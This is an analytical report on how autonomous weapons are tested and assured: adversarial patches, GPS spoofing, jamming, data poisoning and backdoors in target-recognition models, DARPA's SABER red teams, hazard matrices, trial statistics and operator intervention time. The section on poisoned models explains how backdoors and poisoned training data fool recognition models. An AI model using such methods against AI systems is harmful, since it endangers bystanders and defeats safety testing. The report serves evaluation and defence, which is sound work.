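An adversary may still be able to fool a weapon's navigation system if it cannot fool the camera. For example, if a munition is allowed to attack only inside a box ten kilometres wide, and a false satellite signal shifts its calculated position five kilometres west of its true one, it will search an area five kilometres too far east, half of it outside the box. Because the munition calculates that it is still inside, the directive's rule about breaking off will not stop it unless it can check its position, for instance by comparing the satellite signal with its motion sensors or the ground below.

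Jamming can cut the link an operator would use to stop an attack. One response is to give the weapon more autonomy. Bastian's briefing describes work to let drones finish reconnaissance or strike missions without direct human control when an enemy interferes with their signals. Autonomy makes jamming less useful to the enemy but leaves nobody able to correct a mistaken choice of target. It also gives the enemy more reason to deceive the target-recognition model, since no person will check its output.

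### Poisoned models and takeover

Data poisoning happens before the weapon reaches the battlefield. An attacker who can alter the training data or the model may install a backdoor. The model then works normally until a chosen trigger, such as a marking, appears in the image. Ordinary test images do not contain the trigger, so the model with the backdoor can pass with a high score.

An enemy may be able to get misleading data into the training set by manipulating the environment, without breaking into a database. This is the first point on Bastian's diagram. Shaya found that radar models recognised vehicles partly by the ground around them, so an army that knew it was under surveillance might mislead such models by parking its tanks on one kind of surface in peacetime and using another in war.

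Someone who controls the command link or the onboard software does not need to deceive the model. Hartnett and colleagues similarly argue that an intruder in a computer network could probably do far more damage by other means than by subtly altering images. The Department of Defense treats this mainly as a cybersecurity problem and requires repeated cyber testing of autonomous weapons.

### What battlefield red teams do now

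A red team plays the enemy to find weaknesses. According to DARPA's *SABER*, attacks on AI "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings", and the risks to battlefield systems "remain largely unknown". DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) adds that researchers had mostly worked in laboratories, with complete control over the data and access to the model's inner workings.

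SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) is a 24-month programme to build a red team that can attack existing military systems in realistic conditions. The team combines physical tricks, adversarial AI, cyber-attacks and electronic warfare. Under the 2025 plan, it first tries to stop a self-driving ground vehicle from crossing rough terrain, then tries to make a drone fail at reconnaissance or strike missions. Each exercise lasts nine months and includes four experiments. The ground vehicle has colour cameras and lidar (a laser sensor), and the drone has colour and thermal cameras. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the red team has to consider effects on more than one sensor. This makes the test harder than most of the patch experiments, because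 ink that confuses a colour camera may not affect a thermal one.

DARPA scores the red team by a formula:

R = 1 / (θ₁P + θ₂T + θ₃C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance, so if an attack slows the vehicle from 20 to 10 kilometres an hour, P is 0.5. T is the time needed to produce the attack and C is its cost, both converted to a common scale. The weights θ add up to one. A quick, cheap attack that badly damages performance gives a high R. By the third experiment of each exercise, the team is supposed to have raised R 20% above its starting value.

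Including time and cost is sensible, because an attack that takes a laboratory six months is less of a threat than one a platoon can prepare overnight. But the published measures do not count unintended engagements, so a drone that hits a bus is recorded as a failed mission, the same as one that flies home without firing.

The work is still under way. In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million SABER contract for physical attacks and field tests, so its part may run into 2028. BAE Systems has a $3.9 million contract, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning*. Neither announcement includes results. Bastian said in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that the Pentagon's operational test office is a partner in the programme. Through that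 partnership, the findings could reach the officials who judge weapon tests.

### How much do these attacks matter in war?

Hartnett and colleagues concluded that adversarial patches are not a serious threat to overhead detectors, at least with the models and methods of 2022. Woo and Lee's results suggest that they can be when the attacker knows the detector completely. Evidence since 2022 mostly indicates that printed patterns can work at short range against a known model, but lose much of their effect at greater heights, when the viewing angle changes sharply, or against an unfamiliar detector.

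Another argument for discounting printed patches is that an enemy has easier options. Hartnett and colleagues point out that cheap decoys and camouflage already exist, so a patch matters only if it works better. The Marines' cardboard box supports this argument, as do the random patterns that had much of the effect of optimised ones. The AdvTiles tests provide some evidence against it, because ordinary camouflage clothing had almost no effect on the detector.

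If adversarial patches are fragile, the weapon is safer than the laboratory results suggest. But if patches matter little because decoys already suffice, the weapon is no safer, and the developer has been defending against the wrong thing.

An adversary can try to make the weapon miss a real target or attack a false one. Nearly all the recent experiments tried to hide a vehicle or a person, but false targets are the greater danger to bystanders. An attack on an inflatable tank is arguably an unintended engagement, since the commander did not mean to strike a decoy, and it becomes a grave one if the enemy has put the decoy beside an occupied house. An adversary might even want a wrongful strike in order to provoke an incident, a concern in Senator Gallego's letter. The published success rates for concealment are of little use in estimating how easily an adversary could cause such a strike.

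### Evidence of resilience

Under the 2023 directive, the military services must use robust AI so that a weapon is "resilient in real-world settings and against adversarial attacks and spoofing". The directive does not define a passing result. The phrase is missing from the lists of what senior officials verify, although those lists require tests that include possible enemy action. Reviewers could make the requirement more specific by asking for separate evidence on each kind of access an adversary might have.

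| Access | Evidence a reviewer could demand | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Scene | Trials with decoys, nets, disguises and printed patterns at the planned heights and angles, with plain objects of the same size for comparison | Tricks that nobody tried |
| Signals | Flights under jamming and false navigation data, showing when the weapon notices and breaks off | Enemy equipment not yet seen |
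| Training data and supply chain | Records of where the data and model came from, and tests on independently collected images | Backdoors with unknown triggers |
| Command link and software | Attempts by an independent team to take over or alter the weapon, including through its updates | Flaws discovered later |

The scene trials should count false targets as well as missed ones. A certified radius would be useful evidence that the model can resist an adversary who slightly alters the digital image before it reaches the model, but it should not replace any of these trials.

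The red team also needs freedom to improvise and enough time to learn from its failures. If the developer chooses the disguises in advance, the test covers only what the developer has already thought of. The team should know how the weapon's defences work, because an enemy may capture the weapon and study it.

Reviewers should ask for the success rate of the best attack as well as the average across all attacks. If nineteen disguises fail and one works every time, the average is 5%, but an enemy who discovers the one that works can use it on every vehicle. Each weapon running the same software is likely to make the same mistake.

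## How do testers estimate the chance of an unintended engagement?

Reviewers receive indirect evidence in stages, because nobody can directly measure how often a weapon that has never been used in combat will attack the wrong thing. Engineers first analyse the hazards, then run simulations and developmental tests while they can still change the design. Operational testers try out the complete weapon with typical users, and red teams attack it.

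Methods for testing AI are fairly new. A National Academies study concluded in 2023 that the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for testing AI-enabled systems. The Pentagon has since issued a manual on operational testing and two guidebooks on developmental testing, one for AI in general (the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook*, 2025) and one for autonomous systems. Manuals set out what testing is required and guidebooks explain how to do it, according to CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre. The Department of Defense's web page on this work, *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, describes the necessary methods and tools as "still emerging".

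### The military safety standard

Directive 3000.09 requires the Department of Defense to design autonomous weapons in line with Military Standard 882E, its general method for finding and reducing hazards. The department first published 882E as *System Safety* (2012). GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), lists Change 1, dated 27 September 2023, as the current version, and the Department of the Air Force (2026) still referred to 882E in a safety supplement dated 1 May. Officials have been working on a successor, partly because 882E has no guidance on machine learning.

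Engineers rate the severity and probability of each hazard. A hazard is catastrophic if it could kill or permanently disable someone, critical if it could cause permanent partial disability or put at least three people in hospital, marginal if it could make someone miss a day of work, and negligible if any injury would be less serious. Financial and environmental damage have their own thresholds. A matrix converts the two ratings into a level of risk.

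| Probability, with example figures | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (1 in 10 or more) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (1 in 100 to 1 in 10) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (1 in a million to 1 in 1,000) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (less than 1 in a million) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

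The figures are examples from an appendix and refer to the life of a single item. Engineers can also rate a hazard "eliminated" if they have removed it.

The level of risk determines who may accept it. Under Pentagon procurement rules, the service's top acquisition executive must sign for a high risk, and the executive in charge of a group of programmes must sign for a serious one. A representative of the weapon's users must also agree in both cases. The programme's own manager can accept a medium or low risk.

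The matrix does not distinguish well between autonomous weapons. Almost any unintended engagement with a lethal weapon could kill someone, so it is rated catastrophic whether it would kill one person or fifty, and only the probability affects the overall risk level. The "remote" probability band covers a thousandfold range. A single-use munition with a 1 in 2,000 chance of attacking the wrong thing is therefore rated a serious risk, the same as one with a 1 in 900,000 chance. If an army launched 10,000 of each, it could expect five unintended engagements from the first type and probably none from the second.

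No cell in the matrix prohibits a weapon. The standard defines acceptable risk as risk that the appropriate authority "is willing to accept without additional mitigation". The directive doesn't link its three senior approvals to the matrix, so a programme manager's acceptance of a medium risk doesn't replace them.

### Stricter checks for software with more authority

The probability that software will fail is hard to estimate because software does not wear out at a known rate, as a bearing does. The standard therefore classifies software mainly by how much control it has. The highest category is for software that can cause a mishap without anyone or anything else being able to intervene. In the next category, an independent safety mechanism or an operator has time to intervene. The lower categories are for software whose commands need something else to complete them, software that only informs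 decisions, and software with no effect on safety.

Engineers combine the category with the severity of the hazard to get a criticality index from 1 to 5, which determines the checks:

- Index 1: analysis of the requirements, architecture, design and code, plus in-depth safety tests.
- Index 2: the same, without the code analysis.
- Index 3: analysis of the requirements and architecture, plus in-depth safety tests.
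- Index 4: safety tests only.
- Index 5: no safety-specific work.

If a programme skips the work required for index 1 software, engineers must record the software's contribution to risk as high. A munition that picks its own targets while out of radio contact clearly belongs in index 1.

Code analysis, the extra check at index 1, reveals little about a target-recognition model because the model's criteria are in its trained weights. An engineer could confirm that every line of code is correct without learning whether the model mistakes combine harvesters for tanks.

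Hazard analysis is still useful for deciding what to test. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends System-Theoretic Process Analysis, in which engineers look for commands that would be unsafe in particular situations even if every component worked. One example would be a command to continue an attack after an operator has ordered the weapon to stop. According to the guidebook, the method is qualitative and does not directly produce probabilities, and its results depend heavily on the analysts' skill. Testers have to get the probabilities from trials or simulations.

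### What a clean record proves

Suppose a weapon has an unknown probability p of an unintended engagement in each trial. If testers run n independent trials, the chance that they see no unintended engagement is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. With any larger p, a clean record would be less likely than 1 in 20. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives:

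n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the limit is about 3/n. After 300 trials with no unintended engagements, the true rate could still be as high as 1%.

| Clean trials | 95% upper limit on the rate | Unintended engagements expected in 1,000 launches at that limit | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10 | Over 99.9% |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 63% |
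| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in a million | 0.001 | 0.1% |

The limit is the highest rate of unintended engagements that is still reasonably consistent with the test record, and the weapon's true rate may be much lower. But a fairly bad weapon can pass by luck. One that makes an unintended engagement in 1 of every 200 trials on average has a 22% chance of completing 300 trials without any.

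Demonstrating a rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without an unintended engagement, which is impractical for a munition that destroys itself each time. A weapon can also fail this test even if its true rate is well below 1 in 10,000. It would need a rate of about 1 in 43,000 to have an even chance of passing, and at exactly 1 in 10,000 its chance is only 5%. Testers can allow for one failure, but the upper limit on the rate after n trials then rises to about 4.7/n, so they would need about 47,000 trials.

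Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation did the same calculation for driverless cars in 2016. American drivers were causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Developers would have to drive a driverless car 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher.

Testers also have to decide what counts as a trial. If the only vehicles on a test range are valid targets, 300 launches without an unintended engagement provide no evidence about the risk to civilian traffic, because there was none to attack. If each trial is one encounter with a civilian vehicle, the limit applies per vehicle, and the rate per launch depends on how many civilian vehicles the weapon encounters on each launch.

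### How the calculation fails

The formula assumes that the trials are independent, but tests on a range tend to resemble one another. Suppose the 300 launches consist of 30 on each of ten days, and the light and weather on a given day determine whether the weapon works. The testers then have, in effect, only ten trials, and the upper limit is 26% rather than 1%.

The dependence is usually partial. Statisticians often correct for it roughly by dividing n, the number of trials, by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of trials in each group and ρ is the correlation between trials in the same group. With 30 launches a day and a correlation of only 0.1, the 300 launches count as about 77 independent ones, and the limit is nearly 4%.

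The estimate also assumes that the trials are a fair sample of the conditions in which the weapon will be used. Suppose the developer picks the scenarios and leaves out snow, but 5% of wartime launches will take place in snow, where the weapon attacks the wrong target 20% of the time. Errors in snow would then occur in 1% of all launches, and even a million trials without an error over dry ground would not detect them.

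Testers also can't assume a fixed failure rate against an enemy who adapts, because the rate then depends partly on the enemy's choices, which no number of past trials can bound.

### Simulation

The Department of Defense estimates in the guidebook that an autonomous system could easily face billions to trillions of combinations of weather, terrain, clutter, enemy action and other factors. Only simulation can cover more than a tiny fraction of these, and fast simulations can run the weapon's actual software through huge numbers of scenarios. The department still recommends using simulation to complement live testing, not replace it.

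Simulation's main weakness is that extra runs reduce only sampling error. After three million clean runs, the 3/n formula gives a limit of one in a million for the simulated weapon in the simulated world. If the simulated infrared camera never produces the glare that confuses the real one, the limit doesn't account for errors caused by glare. The guidebook warns that testers may lack accurate data for building the models. Vendors may not release the software that testers need, and some decision software works properly only in real time, so speeding it up makes the results less realistic.

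Testers check a simulation by comparing its results with live trials. The guidebook advises them to compare the spread of the results as well as the average. This works for common outcomes, such as how far away the weapon detects a vehicle, but live trials cannot confirm a very low failure rate. Suppose a simulation predicts one unintended engagement in a million launches, but the true rate is one in 10,000. Testers who run 300 live trials would still have a 97% chance of seeing no unintended engagements, so the trials would probably not reveal the error.

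A better check is to compare the steps that lead to a failure in simulation and in reality. Testers can measure whether simulated images have the same contrast and noise as real ones, and whether the model gives the same vehicle similar scores in both kinds of image. If the scores differ on ordinary vehicles, testers have little reason to trust the simulation on unusual ones.

### Looking for rare failures

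Random simulation wastes most of its runs on easy cases. The guidebook recommends software that searches for the conditions in which a weapon's behaviour changes abruptly, so that testers can concentrate their live trials on those conditions. It also recommends randomly varying the lighting, terrain, sensor noise and other settings to produce scenarios that a person might not think of. Both techniques can uncover failures quickly. But when a search deliberately looks for failures, the share of its runs that fail is not the rate at which the weapon would fail in use.

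Importance sampling can convert such results into a rate. Testers make dangerous conditions more common in the simulation, then give each failure a weight:

weight = (how common the conditions are in use) / (how common they are in the simulation)

The estimated failure rate is the sum of the weights of all failed runs, divided by the number of runs.

Suppose a model tends to mistake a farm lorry for a missile launcher when the sun is low behind it, and that one encounter in 10,000 involves a lorry in this light. Testers create these conditions in half of 1,000 runs, and the weapon attacks the lorry in 100 of those 500. They give each attack a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5, or 0.0002. The estimated rate is 100 × 0.0002 / 1,000, or 1 in 50,000 encounters. With ordinary random sampling, testers would need an average of 50,000 runs to see one such attack.

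Feng and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2023 that a related method made safety testing of driverless cars 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. They trained the simulated traffic to behave in ways that exposed the car's weaknesses, then corrected the estimate to account for this.

One important limitation of the method for weapons is that the weights depend on knowing how common each condition is. Traffic engineers can measure how often drivers cut in front of one another, but nobody has comparable records for a future war. If low sun behind a lorry occurs in 1 encounter in 100, the rate in the example becomes 1 in 500.

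The other limitation is that the method gives a precise estimate only for the danger the testers already suspected. In the example, the weapon made no mistakes in the 500 ordinary runs, but by the 3/n rule it could still fail in up to 0.6% of ordinary encounters, 300 times the estimated rate. Testers would need many more ordinary runs before they could treat the lorry as the main problem.

### Developmental tests

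Developmental testers work with a design that keeps changing. The guidebook recommends starting with single components and small experiments, then building up to the complete weapon. Testers can use combinatorial designs to cover combinations of conditions with few tests. Ten factors with four settings each give over a million possible combinations, but a few dozen well-chosen tests can include every pair of settings. These tests are good at finding a fault that appears only when two conditions occur together, such as dust and a low battery. They don't provide a failure rate, because they don't reflect how common each combination is.

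Testers can also plot failures over time to see whether the weapon is improving. The guidebook suggests tracking major and minor failures, incorrect decisions and "loss of control", a phrase dropped from the 2023 directive. If a drone makes eight wrong decisions in its first 100 flights, four in the next 100 and two in the 100 after that, the trend suggests about one in the next 100. The guidebook acknowledges that most models used for such forecasts don't account for changes in the environment, so the forecast holds only if the later flights are as difficult as the earlier ones.

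### Operational tests

The Pentagon's operational test office set the rules for the next stage in *DoD Manual 5000.101*, which took effect on 9 December 2024. The manual covers AI-enabled and autonomous systems and focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. It excludes reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and generative AI until test procedures for them mature. These procedures therefore don't cover a swarm that learned its tactics by trial and error, although the directive's general requirement for realistic testing still applies.

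The manual's best safeguard is an independent test dataset. Developers may see the ordinary test data, but testers must withhold this set so that developers cannot tune the model to it. The set must represent operational conditions, include examples unlike the training data, and allow for false or faulty inputs.

The independent dataset must share no "common instance" with the developer's data. Read literally, this rule excludes identical images but allows near-duplicates like those Shaya pointed out in the radar data. The manual partly deals with this by suggesting that testers measure how closely the test data match the place of use and how much they differ from the training data, but it does not specify how large that difference must be.

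Testers also have to evaluate the model inside the complete weapon, because engineers often compress a model to fit a small onboard computer, which can change its outputs. Training the same design twice on the same data can also produce two different models, so a test result applies only to the trained model that was tested. Among other things, testers record how often the system performs unintended tasks and what the consequences of its errors might be. These are the closest measures in the manual to a rate of unintended engagements.

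The manual makes the chief digital and AI officer responsible for guidance and best practices on testing AI, and for access to shared data platforms. In April 2024, the officer's office published a framework for testing how people and AI systems work together. The office's guidance helps testers choose measures, but the operational test office approves any exceptions to the manual for the programmes it oversees.

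Contracts can limit what testers see. The manual says testers should help write the contracts so that they can obtain the training data, the models and the training details. The guidebook warns that vendors may refuse to share key data, claiming that the data are proprietary. Without the training data, testers cannot check whether the independent set differs from it.

### Red teams

Live-fire testing examines how lethal a weapon is and how well it survives attack, and the manual requires it to include deliberate attacks on the AI. Testers must try data poisoning, deceptive inputs, and querying the model to extract information. Cyber testing has its own rules, and in March Jamison (2026) reported a new manual on it in *War Department Issues Cyber Developmental Test & Evaluation Manual*.

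Reviewers should keep red-team results separate from the results of ordinary trials. If a red team makes the weapon attack a decoy in 3 of 20 attempts, the 15% success rate depends on the team's skill and the time it had, so it does not predict how often an enemy will succeed. The result does show that this is possible and roughly how much effort it takes. A red team's failure is weaker evidence, since a better team might have succeeded.

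### Safety cases

In the guidebook, the Department of Defense concludes that no single test method can provide enough evidence. It recommends an assurance case, a structured argument that connects the evidence to a claim (often called a safety case when it concerns safety). An assurance case starts with a claim about the whole weapon, divides it into smaller claims, and supports each with tests or analysis. It also lists "defeaters", reasons why a claim might be false, with an answer to each.

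For the invented munition that attacks one type of tank, the main claim might be that in open desert it will attack a non-target in fewer than 1 in 1,000 launches. The case would need evidence that the munition's recognition model rarely mislabels local vehicles, that the munition stays inside its assigned area, that few civilians will be there, and that the enemy can't easily deceive it. A defeater might be that all the desert images came from two sites in Nevada. The case would then need images from elsewhere, a narrower claim, or an explanation of why the sites do not matter.

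The main benefit is that a reviewer can see which assumption supports which conclusion. But the numbers are still easy to combine wrongly. Suppose the recognition model mislabels one civilian vehicle in 1,000, and a second check misses one in 100 of those mistakes. If the two errors are independent, the munition attacks one civilian vehicle in 100,000. But if both use the same camera, glare may cause both errors at once, and the rate could be as high as one in 1,000.

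The guidebook acknowledges that overall confidence in a case is hard to calculate when some of the evidence is a matter of judgment. Developers also have a reason to list only the defeaters, or objections to the case, that they can answer, so an independent team should write its own list before seeing theirs.

### Should there be a maximum acceptable risk?

None of the Pentagon's main public rules on autonomous weapons sets a maximum acceptable chance of an unintended engagement. The directive refers to "acceptable levels", the safety standard lets the responsible authority decide what is acceptable, and the operational test manual tells testers to quantify risks "where possible". The example figures in the safety standard come closest to a limit, but they only help determine who must sign off on a risk. Individual programmes or the under secretary for research may have set limits in documents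 that are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether reviewers use one.

The argument for setting a fixed limit on the chance of an unintended engagement is that reviewers can reject a weapon that exceeds it. Testers can calculate how many trials they need, and officials under pressure to field a weapon cannot quietly lower the standard. The United States already sets fixed limits for nuclear weapons. Since 1968, designers have had to keep the chance of an accidental nuclear detonation below one in a billion over a weapon's life in normal conditions, and below one in a million in an accident.

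Militaries don't always keep the numerical limits they set. In 2008 the Pentagon decided that after 2018 its forces would use only cluster munitions that left no more than 1% of their bomblets unexploded. It dropped the deadline in 2017, before it had enough replacements. But because it had published the limit, outsiders could see the change and criticise it.

One argument for judging error rates by context is that weapons and their settings vary. A ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles far from shore endangers few bystanders, and the crew could die if it holds fire. The same error rate would be much worse in a munition searching for vehicles near a town. The unit is also disputed, since rates per launch, per hour and per civilian vehicle would rank weapons differently. A very low limit on the error rate might also be impossible to verify, which would encourage developers to use optimistic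 simulations to meet it.

Rejecting an autonomous weapon could also lead to more deaths if human crews would make more mistakes in the same battle. The guidebook recommends comparing autonomous systems with human performance, but states that the tools for doing so are still in development. It also describes a system that has already behaved in unintended ways several times and has not been tested in some of the conditions expected in an upcoming operation, but could save lives if commanders used it immediately. The guidebook raises the question of whether using this system would be ethical but does not answer it.

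These objections are convincing against setting the same limit for every weapon, but they do not show that officials should approve a particular weapon without a limit. Officials could set a limit for each weapon and setting, such as one unintended engagement in 1,000 launches over open desert with fewer than 20 civilian vehicles in the search area, and state how confident testers must be that the weapon meets it. For 95% confidence, testers would need 3,000 independent trials with no unintended engagements, or fewer trials combined with a simulation whose accuracy they had checked.

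Officials would have to set the limit before seeing the test results, because otherwise they could choose one the weapon had already met. If the evidence supported only a limit of 1 in 100, they could still approve the weapon, but they would have to record that they had accepted ten times the risk they first thought tolerable.

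## Can an operator who is able to intervene do so in time?

A military might accept more errors from a weapon if an operator can call off its mistaken attacks. Directive 3000.09 applies this idea by exempting some operator-supervised defensive weapons from senior review. The Department of Defense requires that operators of these weapons be able to intervene in time, even "in the event of a weapon system failure". It does not specify how many seconds operators should have, or how testers should show that operators can act in that time.

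The exemption for defending crewed ships and staffed bases makes the problem worse because it covers the attacks that leave an operator the least time to stop a mistaken shot. The exemption makes sense if intervening means limiting the damage. For example, a sailor may be too late to stop a gun's first burst at a friendly drone but quick enough to stop the second. But when the target is a crewed aircraft, the first missile may do all the harm, as in the Patriot shootdowns.

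### Counting the seconds

To stop a mistaken attack, an operator has to notice it, understand what is wrong, decide to intervene and send a command. The weapon then has to obey. The intervention works only if:

notice + understand + decide + send + obey < time to impact

A hypothetical munition shows its operator a picture of the target it has chosen as it starts to dive. It is then 1,000 metres from the target and flies at 50 metres a second, so it hits 20 seconds later. The times below are illustrative.

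| Step | Seconds | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Operator notices the alert | 2 | 2 |
| Operator understands the picture | 6 | 8 |
| Operator decides to stop the attack | 3 | 11 |
| Operator sends the command | 1 | 12 |
| Munition breaks off | 2 | 14 |

On average, the operator has six seconds to spare. If the total follows a bell curve across attacks, with a standard deviation of four seconds, about 7% of interventions will come too late. A two-second delay in the video would raise that to about 16%. Starting the dive from farther away would give the operator more time, but the software would have to choose its target from a smaller, less detailed image.

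The same operator might instead supervise five munitions that reach a group of vehicles together and all dive at once, one of them at a bus. The operator notices the alerts in two seconds, then needs nine seconds to understand each picture and decide what to do. If the bus is in the first picture, the munition breaks off after 14 seconds, as before. If it is in the second, breaking off would take 23 seconds, three more than the 20 available. If it is in the fifth, it would take 50. An operator who examines the pictures in random order therefore has a one in five chance of saving the bus.

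A button that stops all five munitions would help if someone had just radioed that friendly troops were in the area. It would help less with the bus, because the operator has no reason to press it until they see the picture that shows the bus.

The timing of the dives matters more than the number of weapons. If each munition dives once, at a random moment in a ten-minute period, the operator will be too late to stop the dive on the bus only if another dive began in the three seconds before. The chance of that is about 2%. But munitions launched together tend to arrive together, and those with the same software may react to the same vehicles at the same moment.

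### How many weapons can one person supervise?

"Fan-out" is the number of robots that one person can supervise to a required standard. *FleetScape* (2026), a paper on an interface for controlling groups of drones, explains that researchers estimate fan-out from activity time, which is how long a robot can work on one round of attention, and interaction time, which is how long that attention takes. In the simplest version, they divide the first by the second. If each munition needs 11 seconds of attention every 55 seconds, the fan-out is five. A developer could truthfully report a fan-out of five even though the operator would miss four out of five wrong attacks if the munitions all dived at the same time.

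According to Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, a universal safe limit on the number of robots per operator is impractical. Fan-out, the number one person can control effectively, varies too much with the task, the interface and the robots' behaviour. American civil rules do set a limit for small drones, barring one person from flying more than one at a time without a waiver (*GURU*, 2026).

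Hunt and colleagues tested noticing, the first step of an intervention. They recruited 34 people online and showed them seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones in four colours. One drone vanished partway through each clip, and participants had to report its colour. Adding or removing two drones between clips made little difference to accuracy, but accuracy fell when eight were added and rose when eight were removed. Participants also tended to find a clip more demanding if the previous one had slightly more drones.

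The sample was small and civilian, and software could flag a missing drone automatically. Still, the result suggests a weakness in tests with a fixed number of weapons, because an operator who copes with twelve may do worse just after a colleague's console fails and eight more appear on the screen.

The largest field trials come from a DARPA programme on swarms of up to 250 air and ground robots. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) studied the swarm commanders during the programme's exercises at military sites. The commanders selected a "play" for the swarm and adjusted it rather than steering individual vehicles, as Adams explained in engineers.scot's *Swarm of more than 100 drones controlled by one person* (2024). They reported their workload, stress and fatigue every ten minutes, and in the final exercise, with more than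 100 vehicles, the researchers also took physiological measurements.

Adams concluded that one person can supervise a swarm of 100 autonomous vehicles. The commanders' estimated workload often crossed the overload threshold, "but just for a few minutes at a time", and they completed their missions, according to Mobility Engineering's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles*. This is encouraging for directing a swarm but not for stopping a single wrong attack, because the hypothetical munition dives for 20 seconds and several could hit their targets during a few minutes of overload.

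### Do people trust the machine too much?

Even an operator with enough time may not use it well. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy warrants. It may lead people to act on the system's bad advice, or fail to act because the system gave no warning. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a system's advice when it deserves trust. It might lead an operator to call off valid attacks, which on a ship under fire could let a missile through.

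*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on a military task, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants classified aircraft as friendly or hostile from features such as wing and tail shape. After five practice rounds, they completed ten rounds in which the features were partly or fully hidden and they had 10 or 7 seconds to identify each aircraft. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random, and participants were told that the adviser was either well tested or still in testing.

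Participants changed their answers 23% of the time. With AI advice, the estimated rate was 19% among those least familiar with AI, peaked at 29% among those with moderate familiarity, and fell to 22% among the most familiar. After AI advice, people who got every practice round wrong changed their answers more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% of the time for those who got every round right.

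These figures measure how much advice influenced people's answers. They are not error rates, because changing an answer after correct advice is sensible. They suggest that a short introduction to AI could leave operators more deferential than no introduction, although the study compared different people and did not train anyone.

Future officers did better in a later version of the experiment. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's recommendation in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the civilians. Those percentages include trials in which the AI was right. When it was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and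 18.2% for civilians, after adjusting for differences between the groups.

The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, and concludes that aversion was much more common than automation bias. That conclusion is less secure, because the cadets' figure seems to include trials in which they had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. The figure is a share of 516 trials, close to the 524 easier rounds in which cadets should have received AI advice of any kind.

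A more realistic test, *Black Box Warfare* (2026, *Journal of Conflict Resolution*), studied serving personnel using a replica of an AI system that helps choose targets. Its two experiments involved 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from human officers than from the AI, especially if many bystanders were at risk. Shereshevsky, who conducted the study with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that they found no automation bias and that giving participants more detail removed the gap between the two sources.

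Shereshevsky warns against relying too much on a single study, but the result is good evidence against assuming that soldiers approve whatever a computer suggests. It is weaker evidence that they would catch a computer's mistakes, because a person can be reluctant to approve AI-recommended strikes in general and still fail to recognise a mistaken one.

Supervising an autonomous weapon also differs from these tasks, and the differences probably make errors more likely. In the experiments, people had to act to follow the machine, by changing an answer or approving a strike. A supervised weapon continues its attack unless somebody stops it, so the attack goes ahead if the operator is distracted. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their design could not test whether people fail to act when nothing prompts them.

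The AI in the aircraft experiments was also wrong about half the time, far more often than a weapon fit for approval would be. The operator of such a weapon might watch hundreds of correct attacks before a mistaken one. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems of varying accuracy. A more reliable weapon would therefore make fewer mistakes, but operators might catch a smaller share of them.

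### When the link is cut

An operator's decision has no effect if the command does not reach the weapon. Designers have to decide in advance what the weapon will do when it loses contact, and every option has drawbacks.

| Behaviour | What the weapon needs | What an enemy could do |
|---|---|---|
| Abort the attack and disarm or crash | A safe place to come down | Use a jammer as a shield |
| Return to base | Fuel, working navigation and a way to land | Jam the navigation as well |
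| Circle and wait for contact | Fuel, and a rule for when it runs low | Keep jamming, or shoot it down |
| Continue under earlier limits | Limits that stay valid without correction | Set out decoys that no operator will check |

Designers can combine fallback actions. A reusable drone might wait two minutes and then return home, while a munition that cannot land might wait and then crash in an empty field. The right choice can change during a mission, since aborting over a town could drop an armed weapon on someone's house.

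How a munition responds to a lost link matters most during the final dive. One design continues the attack unless it receives a command to stop, so jamming can prevent the operator from stopping it. Another breaks off the attack if it stops receiving permission to continue, which is what happens when the link is jammed. The second design is safer for bystanders but still needs time to react. If the munition in the example treats the link as lost after five seconds without a signal and needs two more seconds to break off, jamming that begins in the last seven seconds before impact will not stop the attack.

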